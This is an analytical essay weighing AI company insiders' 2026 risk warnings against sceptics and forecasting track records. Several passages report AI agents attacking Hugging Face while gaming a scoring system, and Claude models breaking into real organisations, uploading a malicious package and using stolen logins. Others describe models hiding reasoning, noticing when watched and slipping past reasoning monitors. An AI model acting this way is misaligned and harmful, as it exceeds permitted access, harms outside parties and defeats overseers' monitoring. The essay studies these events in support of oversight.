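Insiders' private evidence supports some of their claims more directly than others. Some claims are observations of past events, such as a test result or a break-in. Others are inferences from those observations about stronger models or conditions nobody has tested. Still others are forecasts of harm to the wider world. The table sorts some of the claims made in 2026 into these three types.

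| Claim | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that monitoring models' reasoning is becoming less reliable | Pachocki | Observation |
| Some internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" | Anonymous sources of Mills | Observation, second-hand |
| Models smarter than people will succeed in tricking them | A researcher quoted by Mills | Inference |
| Companies cannot responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer | Pachocki | Inference |
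| Within 6–12 months, a group of agents could be able to take over the internet | Amodei | Forecast |
| AI might destroy humanity within a decade | Hubinger, reported by The New Voice of Ukraine | Forecast |

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI rewards its models for good results but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. In theory, training then gives a model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan, so a monitor can read the chain of thought and catch it.

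Pachocki gives three reasons why this works less well than it did. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, adds that models increasingly recognise when somebody is watching them, which makes their behaviour in tests a poorer guide to how they behave elsewhere.

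Insiders infer from these observations that their methods of control will fail on stronger models. This is reasonable, because there is a measured trend and a plausible explanation for it. But Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, for example with monitors that read a model's internal activity as well as its text. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models may be better behaved, but if monitoring is getting worse, researchers have less reason to trust the tests that show the improvement.

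Amodei's forecast requires several more steps. He worries that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027), a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Agents would have to become capable enough, remain as badly aligned and escape their developers' defences. As an illustration, if an outsider gave these steps chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of all three would be 2%. If private evidence about unreleased models then raised the first figure to 90%, the total would rise only to 3.6%. Insiders know more about the first step than the others, since escape would also depend on defences outside their company.

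Amodei forecast what agents could do, and evaluators could test part of that forecast in a sealed network before September 2027. Hubinger's claim of a "nonzero" chance would be true of almost any event, so no outcome could show it to be wrong. He did not intend it as a numerical estimate, but readers need one to judge how worried to be.

### What insiders see, and for how long

Insiders can use unreleased models, read their test records and watch new models in training. They also know how much of the research AI already does. According to figures OpenAI published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, more than half of the tasks its agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning (Fortune, 2026). It is reassuring that people still do this much, but Pachocki expected progress to continue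 until AI systems drive their own development.

Outsiders catch up at very different speeds, as the table shows.

| Private evidence | When insiders could first have seen it | When the public learned of it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early success with reasoning models at OpenAI | Mid-2023 | September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview | Over a year |
| Break-in by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September 2026 | About eight months |
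| Details of the attack by OpenAI's agents | By 13 July 2026 | 26 August 2026, in the full reports | About six weeks |

New capabilities tend to become public because companies sell products and want credit for discoveries. When Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, anyone with the training could check it. The proof confirmed that an unreleased model was exceptionally strong, but showed nothing about whether its developers could control it. A company has less to gain from publishing a safety failure, and often only its own staff can find one.

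Some staff want companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. That would protect the public from criminals using the models, but outsiders might never get to test them, which would make it harder to check insiders' claims about how the models behave.

Even a well-placed insider has a limited view. Pachocki wrote that "no lab" had solved alignment and monitoring, but he has private access to only one company's work. Amodei relied on a published investigation of OpenAI's agents. He understands similar models well, but anyone could read the same evidence. Researchers also cannot read their own models' goals directly. When Anthropic searched its training data for the source of one model's bad reasoning, it found no single cause.

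### The test incidents of 2026

OpenAI's incident began with a test of hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to find a way past the test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days in July. People had previously thought only one or two agents were involved.

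The larger figure came from three outsiders, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers events from 26 June to 13 July. Defense One (2026) reported that the agents seemed mainly to be pursuing the highest possible score and spent much of their time trying to fool the scoring system. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the episode was a "major warning shot" and that parts of it had surprised her. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day but left some questions unanswered, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

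Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July. It had checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. The models were attempting hacking exercises that an outside contractor had built. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

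Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. It now thinks the models read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and pursued the task recklessly even when it might do harm. Its researchers had re-run the Mythos 5 case from various points while changing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

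Anthropic's staff had also missed a case. Their first search overlooked some of the records, and they did not find Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in until August. They then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious. Insiders had held evidence of the break-in for seven months without knowing it, so a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, at least until its staff have looked.

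How often models behave this way depends on the situation they are tested in. About one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic first checked ended in a break-in. The first three incidents involved six such runs, because one model attacked the same target four times. When Anthropic's researchers built an exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The break-in rate is low partly because most of the tests first checked probably had a legitimate solution. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so their rate in real systems could be lower.

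OpenAI also said that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure with the settings and instructions used in ChatGPT, according to Defense One. This reassurance is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 0.1% would still mean 1,000 attacks in a million comparable attempts.

The incidents support earlier warnings about the kind of misbehaviour to expect. Anthropic had described milder examples in its system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. One model had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched for users' login details. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how serious the behaviour could become. Its staff had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

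The case is also some evidence that stronger models could deceive their overseers. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

But the incidents do little to confirm the forecasts of catastrophe. Amodei acknowledges that OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, coordinate with others or pursue goals beyond the task, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. People dispute whether insiders tend to exaggerate, but in this case Anthropic's first account was too reassuring.

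### What outsiders can check now

System cards are still the easiest evidence to get. They contain test results that would otherwise stay private, but the company chooses the tests. The incidents also show that a model can behave worse than its card suggests. Anthropic has promised to publish findings about its models' behaviour more regularly between system cards.

Outside evaluators can examine the underlying records. The investigators at OpenAI stated that, apart from exceptions they noted, the company had removed no information important to their conclusions. METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement. It can read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. By late November Anthropic had begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised, who could in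 principle notice problems before an incident. But these arrangements depend on companies' consent, and few organisations have the skills for the work.

Governments also have access to some models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so this was not another report of the same mistake. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers examine early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

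The public learns less from the American arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the government's framework for reviewing new models. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or how they would respond to a bad result.

Staff can also disclose evidence themselves. The 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many dangerous uses of AI were legal. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap by barring developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to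 assess or manage critical safety incidents, so a researcher on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on other laws.

The newest check comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor should assess both, and an independent committee of the board should make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

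In early December the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for forming their internal teams, hiring their auditors and announcing a plan for technical controls, and 31 January 2027 for putting minimum internal standards in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. Auditors may therefore start work a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

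Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits have no completion date. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board. The public will learn what they found only if the company publishes the findings, a government demands them or an insider discloses them.

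## The sceptical case against high AI risk estimates

Most people who doubt high estimates of AI risk begin with the outside view, asking how often similar warnings have come true. This question doesn't require access to AI companies' unreleased models. They also ask what the people giving the warnings stand to gain, whether those people reached their views independently, and how much would have to go wrong before a catastrophe.

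Most well-known sceptics still think AI is important. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect its economic effects to take decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probability for a catastrophe.

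Other sceptics give numbers, and some are high. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. An intelligence explosion here means runaway progress to AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, puts the chance above 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise Erdil's estimate to about 50%.

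### What earlier technologies suggest

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how slowly technologies spread. After a method is invented, companies have to build products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage takes time, however good the invention is. Narayanan gives an example in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. According to the slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but only 0.5–3.5% of working hours involve it. In November 2026 Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, still thought people were adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable".

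Past alarms also tended to end well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing a US senator tried to criminalise publishing bomb-making instructions online. The government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Some feared harms did occur. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could knock major websites offline, but better software and faster patching contained the problem without restricting access to computers.

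Deciding what belongs on any such list is difficult. Tetlock and colleagues faced this problem when they scored old forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Three did so between 1988 and 2022: India, Pakistan and North Korea. A forecaster in 1988 who wanted a base rate for Pakistan over the next 25 years could have chosen any of three reference classes.

| Reference class | Cases | Became nuclear powers | Base rate |
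|---|---|---|---|
| All states | About 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Plausible candidates, from lists drawn up in 1988 and 1997 | 42 | 5 | 12% |
| States named as having active weapons programmes | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists of candidates, so they count twice in the middle row. Every class is defensible, yet the odds in the last row are about 44 times those in the first. The narrowest class looks best to anyone who knows that Pakistan became a declared nuclear power. But it would have given the same 40% to Iran, Iraq and Libya, which did not. It also has only five cases, so one more success would have raised the estimate to 60%.

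AI fits several reference classes too. One is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, none of which has escaped human control. Another is nuclear weapons, which have taken decades of treaties, inspections and even military confrontation to contain. A third, technologies that outperform people at most intellectual work, has no base rate because there is no earlier case. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because its dangers can emerge without even its developers expecting them. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) summarises Narayanan's position as that AI is close enough to past revolutions for people to have a road map. Choosing between these classes means deciding how independently AI will act, which the two sides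 already disagree about.

A record of false alarms about human extinction has a further weakness, since nobody would be left to record a true one. The record is still some evidence against high risks, because if twenty past scares had each carried a 20% chance of extinction, people would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving them all. But it cannot be used to distinguish a 1% risk from a much smaller one.

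The evidence on slow adoption is also less relevant to catastrophe than it first seems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI systems even if the systems' goals are flawed, which they wrote in 2025 "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also wrote that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it.

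OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before deployment. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

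They still think that known control methods would have prevented the attack, and that extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment. Control here means limits on what an agent can do, whatever its goals. This is a reasonable reading of the incident, but it makes safety depend on companies using these methods. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, disputes that control without alignment is enough. The 2026 incidents do not settle that question, because OpenAI had not properly tried control.

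Kapoor and Narayanan's best remaining evidence is for what they call continuity, the idea that dangers will appear in small, visible forms before they become severe. The agents that misbehaved in 2026 became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. This supports their view, but the incidents that get discovered will mostly involve agents that hid badly, and Anthropic took seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models. The argument would be much weaker if investigators found an agent that had deliberately concealed itself for months, or if the first public sign of a new danger were a disaster.

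The economic half of the argument is harder to test quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, since they expect the economic effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. But Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework only "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that keeps improving its own successors.

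### What companies gain from alarm

A company that warns of its product's dangerous power also promotes the product as powerful. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report appeared on 5 November, about two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

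That is a good reason to give the estimate less weight, but not to ignore it. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) mentions both the redactions and the share sale and still concludes that a crude form of self-improvement is under way, partly because AI agents can help build the simulated workplaces in which companies train the next models.

Companies might also gain from regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could stop dangerous capabilities from spreading only by restricting models that anyone can download. Such a rule would remove cheap competitors to companies that keep their models private. But the limits Pachocki and Amodei proposed in September 2026 would also bind their own companies.

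The journalist Eoin Higgins blames the audience more than the companies. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that people panicked about the July attack because they were willing to believe the industry's stories about powerful agents, when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents properly. But even if OpenAI did fail to restrict them, agents that break into another company when nobody restrains them are dangerous. The count of about 700 agents also came from outside investigators. Salvaggio describes METR, where two of the investigators worked, as having close ties to the industry, but it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from their finding.

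Many people who warn about AI risk give something up by speaking out. Kokotajlo expected to forfeit his OpenAI shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone before 2030, which added to the publicity around AI risk. He gave up a job at a company that was about to go public, though former employees often keep some of their shares. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) mentions his case and treats the panic about rogue AI and the utopian hype as two versions of the same mistake.

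Companies also have reasons to play danger down. Kapoor and Narayanan want them to be liable for what their agents do, which would give companies good reason to describe a break-in as a set-up error. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents tended towards that kind of explanation even without such a rule. Sceptics have interests too, since Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their framework into a book. An incentive alone is not enough reason to dismiss a claim about AI, because nearly everyone who makes such claims has one.

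It is more useful to ask when people warn and what they warn about. If companies were warning mainly to sell products or shares, they would advertise impressive dangers, hide embarrassing ones and warn less once they had the money. The Axios report of 24 November does not fit this pattern well. It appeared five days after Anthropic's planned first day of trading, and its sources said that many staff doubted whether anyone could safely release their companies' best models. Employees who hold shares have little to gain from investors believing that. The incentive argument would be stronger if warnings from inside the company largely stopped over the following year without an improvement in safety that explained it.

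### Who joins a safety team

People who fear AI are more likely than others to apply for jobs making it safe. Suppose that 20% of qualified researchers are very worried about AI, and that they are five times as likely as the rest to join a safety team. About 56% of the team would then be very worried (0.2 × 5 ÷ (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1)) before anyone on it had seen a confidential test result. An outsider would learn nothing about AI from that figure. If the share rose to 75% after two years, with nobody joining or leaving, the increase would be evidence that the team had seen something alarming, or that colleagues had persuaded one another.

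Colleagues also share assumptions and vocabulary, so a hundred signatures on a letter may represent far fewer independent judgements, as when several intelligence agencies repeat the same intercept. Sinha argues that the language used to describe AI distorts how people understand it and misdirects public concern. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the belief in coming superintelligence as a worldview whose assumptions, terms and interpretations of evidence reinforce one another. They say the same of their own view, and add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

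Reactions to the Hugging Face attack show how much professional background affects people's interpretation of the same events. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as models improved, while cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. At least one group was relying heavily on what it already believed. But cybersecurity practitioners, like AI safety researchers, are a self-selected group, and they tend to attribute breaches to poor security.

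Selection does not always make specialists the most alarmed. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that specialists in nuclear proliferation would exaggerate its risks, but the specialists overestimated them less than other forecasters did. Specialists and non-specialists both underestimated, on average, the chance of changes to national borders. Only 15 proliferation specialists took part across the two rounds of forecasts, but the result is still evidence against assuming that anyone who studies a danger for a living must overstate it.

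Selection can also make AI company staff less worried, since some of the most worried people refuse to work there and others resign. People who build models, rather than work on safety, probably join more out of interest in the work than out of fear. A warning from Pachocki, whose job is to make OpenAI's research succeed, is therefore harder to explain by selection than one from a safety researcher. The most informative evidence would come from asking employees to estimate AI risk when they are hired and every year afterwards, including those who leave. If estimates rose together among safety staff and everyone else, selection would explain little of the alarm. If both groups' estimates stayed the same, employees would have learned little that alarmed them since they were hired.

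### How many steps a catastrophe needs

Narayanan gave a short version of the many-steps argument in a September 2026 post about Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI now does. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate the task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and that need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

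His evidence for one of these gaps comes from software companies. AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and he thinks this human bottleneck helps them stay in control.

If five steps each have a 48% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is only 2.5% (0.48⁵). For harm to follow, a powerful system would also have to be badly aligned and get past its developers' defences.

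That multiplication gives the wrong answer if someone estimates each step separately and the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research is easy to automate and a 70% chance that it is hard. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if automation is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of each step | Chance of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is easy to automate | 30% | 90% | 59% |
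| Research is hard to automate | 70% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Average of the two | | 48% | 18% |

Each step on its own still has a 48% chance, but the chance of all five is 18%, about seven times the product of the individual chances. Shared causes also make early steps more informative. If one step occurs, research is more likely to be the easy kind, so the chance of completing the other four rises to 37%, compared with 5% if the steps were independent.

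Piper (2026) makes a similar point about human oversight in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, which argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much of their research as possible to AI over the next two years, until people do little more than read results and review reports. If so, the companies are trying to remove the bottleneck Narayanan describes, and many separate human checks could disappear through one decision. Narayanan agrees that human control could break down at full recursive self-improvement, and would regulate it directly. OpenAI said in September that nobody should pursue a fully autonomous version until it was safe.

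A catastrophe could also come by more than one route. With three independent routes, each with a 2.5% chance, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 7% (1 − 0.975³). Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of an endless list of such routes and prefer to defend against specific ones, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. These differ greatly in their number of steps, so the many-steps argument is much more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can intervene at each of these points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. AI agents can carry out a cyberattack on their own, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan now treat cyberattacks as urgent.

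Anyone can also make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives 11%. The same method can make a catastrophe look likely. If avoiding it takes eight precautions and each has a 90% chance of holding, all eight hold only 43% of the time. Listing the steps helps show which one people disagree about, but the product of their probabilities is only as good as the estimates of how the steps affect one another.

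The sceptical case can be tested by watching whether the steps begin to happen in order. METR's estimate came about six weeks after Narayanan's post and concerns one of the gaps Narayanan described, between automating work and making faster progress. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI help alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Because Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence, outsiders cannot be sure that this step has happened. In the September chart, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI eventually does every task at that level, so a sharp acceleration at that point would be strong evidence against the argument.

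## How insiders, experts and forecasters have done on AI

Academic experts, skilled amateur forecasters and people inside AI companies have all made predictions about AI for specific dates, many of which have passed. Insiders and sceptics disagree about both the pace of progress and the danger, but so far few predictions about the danger have come due.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants: experts in fields relevant to human extinction, and superforecasters with good records on short-range questions. In all, 169 people took part. They gave probabilities for threats from AI, nuclear weapons, diseases and other causes, explained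 them, and tried to persuade one another. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the organisers offered incentives for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

According to Longterm Wiki, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The experts were not necessarily insiders, since someone can study AI for years without seeing a company's unreleased models.

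Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, because they would not face embarrassment if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which fits that explanation. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

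Some of the stubbornness may have been reasonable, since a participant who already knew the other side's best arguments had no reason to change their mind on hearing them again.

### How the near-term questions turned out

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, its summary of the results, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. Three were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This happened in July 2025. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters'.

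| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Neither did well on the olympiad question, where the experts' forecast of 8.6% gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% gives 0.95 (0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible).

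The last column gives the likelihood ratio of each result, treating each group as a single forecaster. If the results were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, and a reader who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress would end up 98% in favour of the experts' view. But all four results came out as they did largely because language models improved faster than expected, much as three agencies' reports may rest on one intercept. If the four results count as one surprise, the combined ratio is nearer 3, and the same reader should end up at about 75%.

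The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both they and the superforecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. In 2024 machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Expecting rapid change made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

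Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public but did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still did not beat the trend formula.

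### Disagreement about the danger

In 2024 the institute published a smaller study of 22 people it had brought together because they disagreed. The concerned participants, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, so the concerned group's odds were about 200 times as high.

The participants looked together for cruxes, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved far towards the other. They expected one of the best cruxes to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. An important crux can have a small expected effect if the answer that would change minds is unlikely. Suppose an alarming test result would raise a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 2%, but the sceptic thinks that result only 5% likely. The expected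 increase is then about a tenth of a percentage point.

The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. Severe harm included outcomes such as extinction or a large fall in population. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might happen.

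The largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), falls between those groups. It was conducted in late 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least 10%. Publishing papers on AI does not make someone good at forecasting it, and researchers' estimates were changing quickly. A similar survey in 2022 estimated that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later the estimate was 2047.

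### The expert panel

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a way to find out what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI. The second survey had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Most of the experts worked in universities or think tanks, and 57 came from industry. The table shows four of the panel's forecasts that can now be checked against events.

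| Question | Date of survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard LiveCodeBench Pro programming problems | Nov–Dec 2025 | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Apr–May 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize problem | Aug–Sep 2025 | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
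| Another Millennium Prize problem solved by end of 2026 | 2026 | Superforecasters: 10% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |

The programming result looks like a five-year error, since AI reached in weeks what the median expert expected by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the experts substantially underestimated progress. But a comment on that post notes that the set had only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. One or two lucky answers could therefore change the score a lot.

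The second row is harder to dismiss as noise. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That raised the record by about 85% of the increase the median expert had predicted for the rest of the year.

The mathematics forecasts show what can go wrong with an outside view. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each carrying a large cash prize. Mathematicians had solved one in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, and many of the panel's more sceptical members cited that record, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). At that rate, 4% a year, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, since many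 of the more optimistic panellists ignored the base rate. Even so, the typical forecast was roughly what someone would have given if they expected AI to solve such problems at the pace people had.

Some sceptics on the panel gave low figures for a different reason. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question depends on the award, a forecast of 10% by 2027 could score well because of that delay, even if it underestimated progress in the mathematics.

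Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another such problem would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this miss alone is not a bad mistake. It is more telling that the panel has repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

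FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, follows the same pattern. According to Aigazine, 23% of LEAP's experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030. When the panel discussed mathematics in the summer of 2025, several members pointed out that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

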